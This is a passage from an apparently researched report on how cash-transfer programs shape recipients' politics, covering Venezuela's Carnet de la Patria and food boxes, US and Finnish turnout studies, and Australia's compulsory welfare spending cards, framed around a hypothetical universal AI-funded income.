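According to a summary of Zucco's *When Pay Outs Pay Off* (2013), Brazil's national cash transfer program won votes for the governing party's presidential candidate in three successive elections, even though the governing party changed during that period. Recipients did not come to identify with either party. They may have rewarded each government for continuing the payments, or they may have been reluctant to risk voting against whoever controlled their money. Asking recipients whether they thought officials could discover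 their vote would help distinguish these explanations.

A universal income guarantee might earn the government less gratitude and political support than PANES did. If every adult received it, nearly every party would promise to keep it, so the governing party would gain little by promising the same. Recipients could still fear personal punishment, because a promise to keep the program would not stop an official from removing one person from it. That fear might be stronger than in these studies, because most of the recipients studied had other income and the Ugandans kept their tools, while Dana would have nothing else to live on.

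## Venezuela's Carnet de la Patria and payments tied to loyalty

In 2017 officials in Venezuela began scanning people's benefit cards at booths beside polling stations. Many voters concluded that they could lose their food benefits if they didn't vote or if they backed the opposition. There is good evidence that the government had punished its opponents before 2017, but weaker evidence that it used the card to do so. Despite the card, the government lost the July 2024 presidential election heavily, but it stayed in power.

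### How clientelism works

Clientelism, the exchange of benefits for political support, usually works in three steps:

1. An official controls a benefit that he can take away from one person, such as a monthly food box.
2. Someone observes how that person behaves. This is often a broker, a local party worker who knows the neighbors, and a database can do some of the same work.
3. The person believes that the benefit depends on what the observer learns.

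Suppose a woman receives $50 a month and thinks there is a 20% chance that officials will discover her vote and stop the money. She would then expect voting for the opposition to cost her $10 a month on average, even if her ballot is secret.

In *How Clientelism Works*, the economist Francisco Rodríguez (2024) models the choice that voters face. Suppose the government's policies are at 0 on a scale and the opposition's are at 1, and a voter's dislike of each party is the square of her distance from it. A voter at 0.6 dislikes the government by 0.36 and the opposition by 0.16, so she would vote for the government in return for a benefit worth more than 0.20. A voter at 0.9 would need more than 0.80. The government therefore gets the most for its money by offering benefits to people near the middle. Because it cannot see their ballots, some will take the benefit and still vote against it.

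Government supporters give up nothing by accepting the benefit, so they will be overrepresented among recipients even if officials offer it to everyone. A high share of party loyalists among recipients is therefore weak evidence that officials turned other people away.

### The lists of people who signed against Chávez

Beginning in late 2002, opponents of President Hugo Chávez organized three petitions for a vote on removing him. More than 4.7 million Venezuelans signed at least one. Nearly 3.5 million people signed the third at official stations over four days in 2003. That petition led to a recall vote in August 2004, which Chávez won with 59%.

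The signatures, unlike votes, were not secret. Luis Tascón, a pro-Chávez legislator, posted the signers' names on his website, saying people could check whether the opposition had forged their signatures. Chávez warned on national television that signers' names would be "registered for history."

In 2004 the list from the third petition became part of Maisanta, a computer program that covered all 12.4 million registered voters. Anyone who typed in a voter's identity number could see whether the voter had signed, where they lived and whether they took part in several social programs. The software spread through public offices after Chávez won.

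In *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011), Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues matched the same database to a national household survey by birth date, sex and local district, because the survey did not give names. After the list circulated, signers' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points, compared with people who had not signed.

In an earlier version of the study, by Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009), the gap in pay between signers and others was steady from 1997 to 2004 and changed in 2005. People who signed the third petition lost about 9% of their earnings, while those who signed only the first two had no measurable loss. This difference is strong evidence that officials used Maisanta, because the program contained only the third list. Signers also became about a tenth less likely to work in the public sector and more likely to have informal jobs, which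 usually pay less.

Non-signers in the same occupations and industries saw no comparable loss, which counts against a slump in the kinds of work signers did as the cause. Some signers may have left government jobs by choice, and that is harder to rule out. In the researchers' 2008 survey, 24% of people who had changed jobs because of a layoff blamed their political opinions. Only about 160 of the 1,248 respondents had changed jobs for any reason, so that percentage comes from a small group.

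The study covers pay and employment, so it does not show that signers lost welfare benefits. But Maisanta already displayed political and benefit records on the same screen.

### The card and the food boxes

Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, launched the Carnet de la Patria ("homeland card") on December 18, 2016, during a severe economic crisis. According to AidData, which tracks Chinese financing abroad, a joint Chinese-Venezuelan fund provided the project's $70 million. The Chinese telecommunications company ZTE helped build a database and a mobile payment system for the card. Cantv, the state telephone company, manages the database, according to Privacy International's *Venezuela hires Chinese telco ZTE to implement ID database*.

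A Reuters investigation, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2018), found that the database could store a person's income, medical history, benefits, party membership and whether they had voted. Anthony Daquin, a former government adviser who had visited ZTE in China a decade earlier, told Reuters that officials wanted "citizen control." He said intelligence agents detained and beat him after he raised concerns. The government did not comment on his account.

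The card soon became hard to avoid. The *Preliminary Report on the Venezuelan Migrant and Refugee Crisis in the Region* lists food, medicine, fuel, housing, university places, jobs and pensions among the things that required the card. The report comes from the Organization of American States (OAS), a regional body that was highly critical of Maduro. A diabetic man told Reuters that a state doctor had refused him an insulin prescription because he had not enrolled. Caracas Chronicles' *Reuters Confirms the Carnet de la Patria Is Utterly Evil* (2018) also described his case.

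The most widespread benefit was a box of subsidized food from local committees known as CLAPs. By 2022 the program reached about 90% of households. Rodríguez explains that groups aligned with the government choose most of the nine members of each committee. The committee gives the boxes to neighbors, each of whom usually distributes them to no more than 15 families. These neighbors would rarely know how a family voted but could easily know whether it had attended an opposition rally.

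Accounts differ on whether families needed the card to get the food. Penfold (2018), in *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections*, writes that families had to renew the card to keep receiving boxes. Rodríguez, describing the program a few years later, writes that the government encouraged households to register but did not require them to.

### The red points

For the regional elections of October 2017, the government set up booths called "red points" next to polling stations, where people could renew their cards. Some voters said they had to leave the card at the booth and collect it after voting. Penfold writes that by late afternoon workers could see who had not yet renewed, and contacted them to urge them to come.

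The booths returned for the presidential election of May 2018. That April, Maduro said he intended to reward people who voted and then registered their cards at a red point. "You give, I give," he told a rally. He later backed away from this promise, which would have broken Venezuela's law against buying votes. The OAS reported that some cardholders received text messages in which Maduro thanked them for their support.

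Scanning a card can show that someone came to the polling station, but not how they voted. Knowing who had voted was still useful to the government, because its support was strongest among the poorest Venezuelans, who were also the most likely to need government food. Getting them to the polls could win an election without changing anyone's mind. Voters who had just handed over their cards might also have doubted that their ballots were secret.

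### Proven discrimination and suspected discrimination

Penfold believes the red points were the main reason the government won 18 of 23 states in October 2017, after polls had shown the opposition ahead in the largest cities. His figures support this less well than he suggests. In the polls he cites, 63% of people registered for the food program had voted, barely more than the official national turnout of 61%. Of the registered people who voted, 60% chose the government, compared with 54% of voters nationally, but this could be because government supporters were keener to enroll.

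Penfold reports that in a telephone survey by electoral experts working for the opposition, 31% of opposition supporters who used the card had voted for the government. Fear might explain this, but so might anger at the opposition's leaders, who had led months of street protests. Penfold also considers ballot stuffing as a possible cause of the government's gains. He acknowledges that nobody could confirm on a wide scale that officials made people vote before renewing their cards.

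Members of some local committees admitted that they discriminated. One told the anticorruption group Transparencia Venezuela that people who opposed Maduro "shouldn't ask for the bags because it's not fair." In the Caracas district of La Pastora, a recipient said some residents stopped receiving food after opposition legislators visited. Freddy Bernal, who ran the program nationally, called the accusation of political bias "a complete lie."

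No survey shows how often committees withheld food boxes as punishment, and recipients could not always tell. About half of the population received boxes irregularly in 2022, so a missing box could mean that the committee had punished the family or that the food had run out. Committees could therefore punish people and blame the shortage, and families could also wrongly believe they had been punished.

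An unexpected election let Rodríguez measure how the government distributed food when it needed votes. In November 2021 an opposition candidate was leading the count for governor of Barinas, Chávez's home state, when the Supreme Court ordered a new election for January. Rodríguez used interviews with 2,500 heads of household to compare food deliveries in Barinas with those in Apure, a similar neighboring state that did not vote again.

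He estimated that the new election nearly quadrupled a Barinas household's odds of receiving at least one box. The extra food went especially to people who had voted for minor parties in November. They received about 26% more boxes than government voters, as his model of voters near the middle predicts. However, the share of households receiving food rose less in Barinas than in Apure before the January vote, and part of the measured effect comes from the sharp drop in Barinas afterward.

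The Barinas results suggest that officials used food to win over undecided voters rather than to starve opponents. People in Barinas were no more likely than those in Apure to say their boxes came with political conditions. The opposition still won by 14 points. People who received more boxes were somewhat more likely to switch to the government, but the link was not statistically significant when Rodríguez compared people within the same municipality.

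### The election of July 2024

The presidential election of July 28, 2024 tested the government's control nationwide. Venezuelan voting machines print tally sheets, and opposition volunteers collected copies from more than four fifths of the machines. The sheets showed the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, beating Maduro by about two to one. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner with just over half the vote and never published results for individual polling stations.

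Many people who depended on the government must have voted against it. Penfold reported that 63% of the population held the card in 2017. If the same share of voters held it in 2024, and everyone without a card chose González, he would still have needed nearly half of the cardholders to reach two thirds of the vote.

This shows that the threat was too weak to decide the election, but not that the card had no effect, since Maduro might have done even worse without it. One reason may be that people had less to lose from the food program than its reach suggests. Using a 2020 survey, Rodríguez calculates that the boxes supplied about 7% of the food an average household consumed, whereas Dana would lose her entire income. Another reason is that a threat to stop someone's payments loses force when people expect the government to lose office. Officials would also have found it hard to punish millions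 of opposition voters without knowing who they were.

Maduro stayed in power after the vote and began a new term in January 2025 with the support of the courts and the armed forces. Venezuelans had voted against him despite the pressure on them, but they could not make officials accept the count. Citizens in the earlier illustration likewise had no leverage from their votes once the people in power could ignore election results.

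### What has become of the system in 2026

American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, but the payments continued. In June her government began paying a "contingency bonus" to help families cover their immediate needs, according to El Carabobeño's *Inicia entrega del "Bono de Contingencia 2026"* (2026). Aray (2026) reported in *Sistema Patria* that people were still receiving confirmation of their bonuses in late October, by text message and through the wallet app of the Patria system, the platform behind the card.

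The government pays some groups far more than others. In August 2026, heads of household received a bonus of 11,190 bolívares, while staff in positions of trust at state bodies received 80,119 or more, according to CiudadCCS's *Sistema Patria activa bonos del 3 al 8 de agosto*. The larger payment is closer to a salary supplement than to welfare, but it gives the officials who run the state a strong incentive to keep their jobs.

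It is unclear whether officials still ask for the physical card or consider people's politics when they choose recipients, though the system would still make this easy. *Watch the Watchers* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that the platform's web domain belongs to the ruling party rather than to any state agency.

### The four powers in Venezuela

Alaska's rules let politicians shrink the dividend but make it hard for them to single anyone out. Venezuela's system does not effectively protect recipients against general cuts or against being singled out.

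| Power | Who holds it | How well rules restrain it |
|---|---|---|
| To fund the payments | The national government | Hardly at all |
| To set their size | The national government, which announces bonuses as it goes | Hardly at all |
| To decide who gets them | Officials who run the Patria system; local committees for food | Hardly at all, despite the law against vote buying |
| To move or stop them | The government, through its own wallet; neighbors who deliver the food | Hardly at all |

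The law against vote buying gives voters little protection because the government also controls the institutions that should enforce it. Maduro's government stripped the elected legislature of its powers after the opposition won control of it in 2015, and the Supreme Court annulled the first Barinas election when the opposition was ahead.

A ban on combining benefit records with political ones would have made both Maisanta and the card less dangerous. An official deciding whether to pay someone does not need to know whether that person signed a petition, joined a party or voted. The ban would have done less about the food boxes, since the neighbors who deliver them can watch a family without a database.

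## Which benefits make recipients politically active

Benefits can make people more politically active, although Venezuelan officials used them to pressure voters. In the United States, Social Security, the public pension program, helped turn retirees from the least active age group into one of the most active. Programs for poor people have usually had weaker or briefer effects, and some may have discouraged recipients from taking part in politics. The amount of money seems to matter less than who else receives it and how officials treat applicants.

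### How a program can change its recipients

Policy feedback is the effect of an existing program on the political behavior of its recipients and the public. *The Politics of Policy* (Clinton and Sances, 2018) traces the idea that new policies create new politics to E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 study of American tariffs.

Political scientists describe several ways benefits can make recipients politically active. A steady income and free time make it easier to follow the news, attend a meeting or vote. A shared stake in a program gives recipients a reason to pay attention to politics, and gives parties and interest groups a reason to recruit them. People also learn about government from the agency that pays them. If a woman complains about a missing payment and the office fixes it, she may conclude that officials listen to people like her, but if the office ignores her, she may decide that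 voting is pointless too.

### How retirees came to defend Social Security

When Social Security began in 1935, it offered small pensions to a fraction of retirees. By the 1970s it covered nearly all older Americans, and its benefits kept most of them out of poverty and rose with prices. In *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* (2012), the political scientist Andrea Campbell writes that by the early 1980s older Americans had overtaken younger people in voting, donating to campaigns and contacting officials.

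In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting Social Security benefits for people who retired early and delaying cost-of-living increases. Older Americans responded with a surge of letters to Congress, and politicians soon dropped the proposals.

Poorer retirees were especially active on Social Security, although richer Americans usually participate more in politics. Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, attributes the poorer retirees' activity to their greater dependence on the program. In 1992 the poorest two fifths of older Americans got more than 80% of their income from Social Security, compared with 18% for the richest fifth. A 10% cut in benefits would therefore have cost the poorer group about 8% of their income and the richest about 2%.

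Campbell used a 1990 survey that included 235 people aged 65 or over. The richer they were, the less likely they were to have contacted an official to complain about Social Security payments. Voting or donating with the program in mind was most common among those with moderate incomes. A poor retiree might care a lot about Social Security but have no money to give a candidate.

Other advantages made up for retirees' low incomes. Retirees reported more than 12 hours of free time a day, compared with five for people aged 35 to 49. In 1996 the political parties contacted poor retirees about as often as rich ones, but among younger people they contacted the rich more often. Half of older Americans belonged to AARP, a lobbying and membership group, and many poorer retirees heard political news at senior centers. Retirees also felt no shame in demanding benefits they believed they had paid for.

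The survey is small, and some of the complaints may have been about late checks rather than national policy. Rising education may also have made older Americans more active over the same decades. But the survey is evidence against the idea that dependence necessarily keeps people quiet, since those who relied most on Social Security were the most likely to complain about it. They could complain safely because officials paid benefits by formula and could not cut a pension in retaliation.

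### What welfare clients learned about speaking up

*Lessons of Welfare* (Soss 1999) studied people who had more reason to fear the officials paying them. It compared clients of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main cash welfare program for poor families, with people on Social Security Disability Insurance, which workers earn through their contributions. AFDC clients tended to see speaking up as useless or risky, while disability insurance clients were more likely to expect a response. Soss argues that both groups took their experience with one agency as evidence of how government works in general.

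According to the summary in *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen 2024), AFDC clients felt more politically capable than other citizens and took pride in having learned to navigate a difficult system. They still voted less, because they doubted that the government would listen.

Soss's comparison shows how clients reasoned, but it cannot prove that the programs caused their views. People on disability insurance had work histories that many AFDC clients lacked, and they may have trusted officials more to begin with. Later research found that welfare reforms in the 1990s, which aimed to reduce dependence on cash welfare, increased turnout among low-income women in presidential elections. This may be because fewer women had discouraging encounters with welfare offices. But the finding also fits the view of some theorists, such as Lawrence Mead, that requiring recipients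 to look for work helps draw them into civic life.

### The Oregon lottery and the expansion of Medicaid

Two studies of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes, offer stronger evidence of cause and effect. In 2008 Oregon had 10,000 Medicaid places for uninsured adults and about 90,000 people on a waiting list, so it drew names at random. *The Impact of Medicaid Expansion on Voter Participation* (Baicker and Finkelstein, 2019) compared the voting records of people whose names were drawn with those of people whose names were not.

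Winning only gave people the chance to apply. By that November's presidential election, winners were 27 percentage points more likely than losers to have had Medicaid, and they were 0.69 points more likely to vote. If the lottery affected voting only through insurance, Medicaid raised turnout by 0.69 ÷ 0.27, or about 2.5 points. Turnout among the losers was 34%. The overall increase was only marginally significant, and nearly all of it was among men. Baicker and Finkelstein found no increase in the 2010 midterm election. They could not follow the two groups further because Oregon offered the losers another lottery.

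In 2012 the Supreme Court let each state decide whether to expand Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law. Clinton and Sances compared similar counties in states that expanded the program in 2014 and states that did not. Where many residents qualified, the expansion raised voter registration by three to four percentage points, and the effect lasted through 2016. It also raised turnout by as much as three points in 2014, but that effect had disappeared by 2016.

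Registration did not detectably rise in counties where few people qualified, which suggests that the new voters were mostly recipients rather than opponents of the law. County figures cannot confirm this, because they do not show who voted.

Baicker and Finkelstein find it puzzling that these effects faded so quickly, because Medicaid kept protecting people from medical bills and other research suggests that voting is habit-forming. One possible explanation is that applying for insurance put people on the voter rolls without giving them a lasting reason to vote. Federal law requires public assistance agencies to offer voter registration.

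### Casino payments and the next generation

Permanent cash payments may have larger effects on children than on the adults who receive them. In the late 1990s a casino opened on the Eastern Cherokee reservation in North Carolina, and every adult member of the tribe began receiving a share of the profits. The payments averaged about $4,700 a year and raised household incomes by 20–25%. Members had good reason to expect the payments to continue indefinitely.

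Researchers were already following 1,420 children in the area, about a quarter of them American Indian. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) matched these families to voting records. The payments had no effect on whether parents voted, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but small changes. But the payments increased adult voting by 8 to 20 percentage points among children from the poorer families, who were in their teens when the money started. Children from better-off families were unaffected. The published version, *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (2020), reports the same pattern.

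Akee and colleagues suggest that the money helped poorer children finish high school on time and develop social skills that make people more likely to vote. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate is based on about 300 American Indian children from one region. Their parents had also voted much less than their neighbors before the casino opened, though the researchers adjusted for this.

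The tribal government made the payments, but the researchers measured voting only in non-tribal elections, so they could not tell whether recipients became more active in tribal politics, where they might have influenced the payments.

### A trial of $1,000 a month

A large American experiment came closer to testing the effect of money alone. Nonprofits gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. David Broockman and colleagues report the political results in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2024).

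The larger payments did not change political participation. The results rule out an effect as large as the usual turnout gap between richer and poorer people, so other differences between these groups must account for much of that gap. Party loyalty, trust in government and support for democracy did not change either. There was some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, even as a condition for government benefits.

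Recipients also felt slightly warmer toward their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money. *Key Findings*, a summary by OpenResearch, which ran the study, suggests that people in a better mood may think more kindly of whoever is in office. In interviews, almost all recipients said the money had not affected their political activity. One had started going to political events, but only because she had made a politically active friend while volunteering.

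These results show that an extra $12,000 a year does not by itself make adults more politically active within three years. They are much weaker evidence about a permanent public income. No election could extend or cancel the payments, so recipients had nothing to defend at the polls. They were also too few and too scattered for a party to court them. Social Security recipients, by contrast, became a constituency over decades, and AARP helped organize them. The trial was also too short to show how children who grow up with a guaranteed income would vote.

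### Finland changed the rules instead of the amount

The Finnish government tested the effect of removing conditions from a payment. In 2017 and 2018 it gave 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people a basic income of €560 a month, about the same as their ordinary benefits. They kept the money even if they stopped looking for work or found a job, whereas other unemployed people could face sanctions for the first and lost their benefits for the second.

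Hirvonen and colleagues found that the basic income raised turnout in municipal elections by about three percentage points, from 36%. Among people who vote only sometimes, turnout rose by six to eight points. The effect persisted in national elections after the payments had ended.

Extra money does not seem to explain the increase. Only recipients who found a job ended up with more income than they would otherwise have had, and their turnout did not rise. The increase came from people who remained unemployed. This comparison is less reliable than the main result, because people who find work differ from those who do not. But surveys found that recipients trusted politics more and were more confident that they could influence it. This fits Soss's account better than Mead's.

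The Finnish government told recipients that they were in an experiment but did not tell the comparison group. Some recipients may have voted because they felt the government had taken an interest in them, and that feeling might fade if everyone received the same payment.

### Do payments pacify people?

If guaranteed payments made people politically passive, turnout should fall when people receive them. None of these studies found clear evidence of that.

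| Program | Effect on turnout | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon's Medicaid lottery | About 2.5 points higher | No sign of it two years later |
| Medicaid expansion, where many people qualified | Up to 3 points higher | Gone within two years |
| Casino payments, parents | None | – |
| Casino payments, children of poorer families | 8 to 20 points higher | Found in adulthood |
| $1,000 a month in the United States | None | – |
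| Basic income in Finland | About 3 points higher | Continued after payments ended |

Studies of whole communities also find that cash payments raise turnout. Araújo found that a large unconditional cash program in Brazil increased it by three percentage points. Hirvonen and colleagues cite research finding that Alaska's dividend raised turnout too. That result matters because the dividend is permanent and nearly universal. However, Alaska abolished its income tax shortly before the first payment, which makes the dividend's effect harder to isolate.

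However, turnout doesn't fully test whether payments pacify people. In the theory of oil states, rulers use payments to discourage people from joining the opposition, and people could vote more often while becoming less critical of the government. The warmer feelings toward governors in the American trial are a small sign of this, as is the increased support for governments after some cash programs. Most people in these studies could also criticize the government without risking the payment. AFDC clients felt less safe doing so, and their experience suggests that payments can keep people silent when an official has discretion over each case.

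### Which features of a program matter

**Respectful administration** has the best experimental support, because Finland changed the conditions while keeping the basic payment about the same. But the change removed several burdens at once, so it is unclear whether recipients responded to the end of job-search checks, the security of the payment or something else. Hirvonen and colleagues note that Finns attach little stigma to receiving benefits, so the effect might differ in a country where people look down on welfare recipients.

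There is weaker evidence for **visibility**, the idea that people are more likely to defend a program if they know the government provides it. Sances and Clinton, in *Policy Effects, Partisanship, and Elections*, found that expanding Medicaid made people 2.2 points less likely to support repealing the Affordable Care Act. A Russell Sage Foundation summary of their research notes that the expansion had less effect on opinion in states with Republican governors, who may have hidden its connection to the law. Those states may also have had more residents who disliked the law for partisan reasons.

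**Universality** is hard to separate from a program's age and size. Social Security covers nearly all retirees, but it is also old, generous and well known. The casino payments went to every adult in the tribe and did not make parents vote more. A universal AI income might lack one of Social Security's advantages, since retirees are a distinct group that parties and lobbyists can appeal to. If everyone received an AI income, no politician could ignore the recipients, but Dana might have little else in common with them and disagree with many about how large the payment should be.

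**A sense of having earned the benefit** has the least direct evidence, and none of these studies varied that belief while keeping the rest of a program the same. Franklin Roosevelt said that workers' contributions gave them a "legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions, and Campbell thinks this belief helped retirees demand benefits without embarrassment. The Finnish recipients had done nothing to earn a basic income and still voted more, so turnout can rise without this belief. The belief could matter more when politicians threaten a cut. People who had never paid in would need another reason to claim an AI income as theirs, such as a legal share in the fund that pays it.

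## Australia's restricted spending cards for welfare recipients

Since 2007 the Australian government has put part of some people's welfare payments on cards that do not work for alcohol, gambling or cash withdrawals. They still receive the full amount. The policy, called income management, began in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory. In 2022 Australians elected a Labor government that had promised to end compulsory cards. Labor abolished one of the cards, but in July 2026 about 33,000 people were still on income management, and few had chosen it.

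### From the BasicsCard to the SmartCard

Income management was part of the government's response to a 2007 inquiry into the sexual abuse of Aboriginal children. It covered 73 remote communities, their outlying settlements and ten groups of town camps, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Income management*. Almost everyone affected was Aboriginal, so the government suspended the Racial Discrimination Act to make the policy legal. The government put the restricted money on the BasicsCard.

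In 2010 a Labor government restored the act and extended income management to the whole territory. The new rules did not mention race and applied to people who had spent a long time on certain benefits, including unemployment and parenting payments. The threshold was more than one year out of the past two for people aged 25 or over, and three months out of six for those aged 15 to 24. About 90% of the people these rules covered in the territory were Indigenous.

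A conservative government began trials of a second card, the Cashless Debit Card, in 2016. In the first trial areas, Ceduna in South Australia and the East Kimberley in Western Australia, it covered everyone on a working-age benefit and restricted 80% of the money. The government later extended it to other regions, including Bundaberg and Hervey Bay in Queensland. Labor replaced it in March 2023 with the SmartCard, which uses the same technology.

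| | BasicsCard | Cashless Debit Card | SmartCard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Since 2007; no new users since September 2023 | 2016–2023 | Since 2023 |
| Share of payment restricted | 50–90% | 50–90% | 50–90% |
| Where it works | Registered shops | Most shops that take debit cards | Most shops that take debit cards |
| What it blocks, besides cash | Alcohol, tobacco, gambling, pornography | Alcohol, gambling | Alcohol, tobacco, gambling, pornography |
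| Users | 7,552 in July 2026 | 16,616 in September 2022 | 25,517 in July 2026 |

Most of the table comes from the Australian National Audit Office, and the 2026 figures come from the Department of Social Services' *Income Management (IM) and enhanced IM* (2026). The law sets the restricted share according to a person's circumstances, and most people in the territory have half of their payment restricted. Under the 80% rule of the first trials, Dana could freely spend only $400 of her $2,000 a month.

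### How a card refuses a purchase

The BasicsCard works only in shops registered with the scheme. It is not linked to an ordinary bank account, so people cannot use it to pay bills themselves. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, sends the money to a landlord or power company for them.

The two later cards work more like ordinary debit cards, and people can use them online. Some shops have terminals with "product-level blocking", which declines the card if any item at the checkout is on the restricted list. The customer can then leave that item behind or pay for it another way. The restriction depends on the account and the shop's equipment, although a government could also write such rules into digital money itself.

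Private companies run much of this system. Indue, a financial company, was the main contractor for the Cashless Debit Card and provided its accounts and cards, while the technology firm DXC supplied the blocking software. After Labor abolished that card, Services Australia invited only Indue to submit a quote for the SmartCard and kept the company as provider.

The cards also prevent purchases that nobody meant to block. The Parliament of Australia's *Key issues raised*, part of a 2024 inquiry by its human rights committee, describes parents who could not pay for school excursions because the school took only cash. Others could not buy used textbooks or a secondhand refrigerator. A researcher found in 2017 that no shop accepting the BasicsCard in central Bankstown, a Sydney suburb, sold halal meat. At one housing provider in the Northern Territory, 70 families risked eviction because the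 scheme's paperwork had kept their rent from arriving.

Cardholders who wanted alcohol could often get it anyway. Some traded their card, or goods they had bought with it, for cash. Shelley Bielefeld, an academic who interviewed cardholders, said those who did this always received less than the card was worth.

### Why some people wanted the cards

Supporters hoped the cards would leave more money for food and rent and less for drinking and gambling. They also hoped to protect people, especially older women, from relatives who pressed them for cash. Some people told the 2007 inquiry that they favored such a measure, though the inquiry did not directly recommend one.

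The best case for income management comes from Cape York, in northern Queensland, where Aboriginal elders and other respected local people help decide who needs it. The Family Responsibilities Commission, set up under state law, invites a person to a conference before deciding whether to restrict their money. An order lasts no more than 12 months, and the person can ask for a review at any time. By 2022–23, about twice as many people had volunteered for restrictions as were under orders. Tammy Williams, who heads the commission, told the 2024 inquiry that the commission assumes adults can manage their own lives.

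A women's council in central Australia reported that some Aboriginal people with brain injuries also chose income management to make sure they could cover basic costs. One man told officials that it left him "Sunday money" at the end of each payment period. These examples show that some people find a restricted account useful, but they are weak evidence for forcing one on people who do not want it.

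Some critics opposed local control as well. Padraic Gibson, a researcher at an Indigenous research institute, objected to committees that would identify "bad people" and control their money. Elise Klein, a public policy researcher, said that community panels in the first Cashless Debit Card trials had caused discord and misused private information, and that the government soon withdrew the panels.

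Before 2007, the Arnhem Land Progress Aboriginal Corporation, which runs stores in part of the Northern Territory, offered a voluntary food card there after consulting local communities. Customers chose how much to put on it and which relatives could use it. Rob Bray, who helped evaluate income management, told the inquiry that the card had worked well until the government moved people's money onto the BasicsCard.

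### What the evaluations found

The government based its case for the Cashless Debit Card largely on a A$1.6 million evaluation by the consulting firm Orima Research. The New Daily (2018) reported that the social services minister, Dan Tehan, cited the evaluation's findings on alcohol, drugs and gambling as evidence that the card was helping.

In 2018 the auditors judged the government's monitoring and evaluation inadequate and said it was hard to tell whether the trial had reduced social harm. They also rechecked some figures officials had given the minister. After allowing for the time of year, they found that emergency call-outs between April and October 2016 were 17% higher than a year earlier. Officials had reported that school attendance was up, but among Indigenous students it had fallen. These comparisons do not show that the card caused harm, since other things may have changed in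 the same months. In *Improvements to Cashless Debit Card trial*, Tehan welcomed the audit as confirmation that the trials were on track.

The auditor-general found in 2022 that the government had expanded the card without an effective second evaluation or a cost-benefit analysis, according to InDaily Queensland's *It costs $36.5 million a year* (2022). When the auditors examined the SmartCard in 2024, the Labor government also had no plan yet for evaluating it.

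Researchers have studied the older scheme more thoroughly. A team that included Bray and Matthew Gray evaluated income management in the Northern Territory from 2010 to 2014, looking at outcomes including alcohol, spending, financial harassment, child neglect and school attendance. It found no consistent evidence of a significant benefit. Gray and Bray think one reason is that most participants never had the problems the policy was meant to solve. In a University of Queensland survey at four sites, 87% of respondents reported no problems with alcohol and 91% reported none with gambling. Some may have played down their problems, but the government restricted their money without first checking whether they had any.

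The most worrying results concern children. The government introduced income management in one community after another from 2007, so Doyle, Schurer, Silburn and their coauthors could compare places that already had it with places still waiting. Schurer told the inquiry that babies whose mothers were on the scheme during pregnancy weighed 85 grams less on average and spent 45% more time in hospital in early childhood. School attendance fell by 5% after the scheme began.

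This design is much stronger than comparing one region before and after, because anything that changed across the whole territory at once would have affected both groups of communities. It could still mislead if another policy reached each community at the same time as income management. The studies measure the effect of introducing the scheme, so some of the harm may have come from a confusing start rather than from the restrictions themselves. Even with these limits, income management seems to have made some children less healthy, although it was meant to protect them.

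The end of the Cashless Debit Card offered another test. If the card had been preventing much drinking and gambling, both should have increased once people could spend their money freely. A University of Adelaide review published in 2024 observed no effect on alcohol misuse, gambling or community safety around Bundaberg and Hervey Bay. Former cardholders there generally said they could manage their finances better afterwards.

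### How people could leave

In July 2026, only 1% of people on income management were there because of an individual assessment of their circumstances, and 6% had opted in (Markham and Klein 2026, *Labor promised to end compulsory income management in 2022*). The rest met general criteria, usually long-term unemployment.

In Australia, general criteria let the government restrict the spending of thousands of people without showing that any of them had misused money. Such criteria can also protect people from a hostile official, as they do in Alaska, where nobody has to show good behavior to receive the dividend. An Aboriginal legal service contrasted the Australian approach with guardianship law, which presumes that adults can handle their own finances unless medical evidence shows otherwise. People on income management have to apply for an exemption.

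Services Australia's *Exemptions from enhanced Income Management* lists the grounds for exemption as of September 2026. People without dependent children qualify if they are full-time students or apprentices, have recently received less than a quarter of the usual benefit, or are on one particular payment. Parents must satisfy officials that they are not financially vulnerable and that their children are, for example, attending school or up to date with vaccinations. An unemployed person without children therefore has no right to an exemption for never having missed a bill.

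Lawyers told the 2024 inquiry that a typical exemption application took them at least 25 hours. One mother in a remote area, who had been on the scheme for 13 years, was still waiting for an answer five months after applying. Exemptions then lasted no more than a year, but they now continue unless the person's circumstances change.

Approval rates for Indigenous applicants have also risen. In 2010 officials approved 34% of their applications and 81% of those from other people. By 2024 the figures were 91% and 98%. But these rates exclude people who never applied. Bielefeld found that some people had given up on regaining control of their money, much like the American welfare clients who told Soss that speaking up was pointless.

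### Why the election ended only one card

Labor's promise appeared to cover both the BasicsCard and the Cashless Debit Card. In April 2022 its social services spokesperson, Linda Burney, said both should be voluntary, according to *Labor rewrites history on cashless welfare* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026). Malarndirri McCarthy, now the minister for Indigenous Australians, says Labor agreed to abolish only the Cashless Debit Card. As a senator in opposition, she had called forced income management unfair, discriminatory and racist.

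After the election, people in Bundaberg, Ceduna and the other trial regions could leave the card. Only 181 chose to join the new scheme, by a rough count fewer than 2% of those who had a choice. The law required more than 3,800 others to move to the SmartCard because they lived in the Northern Territory, Cape York or nearby Doomadgee.

In June 2026 the social services minister, Tanya Plibersek, removed expiry dates that would have ended parts of the compulsory scheme. The Greens tried to restore them in September, but Labor and the conservative Coalition voted the motion down, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor extends racist and failed compulsory income management indefinitely* (2026). Markham and Klein, who oppose the scheme, write that parliament will not have to revisit it until 2033. The budget provides A$49.5 million a year for the scheme in the long run, or about A$1,500 for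 each person now on it.

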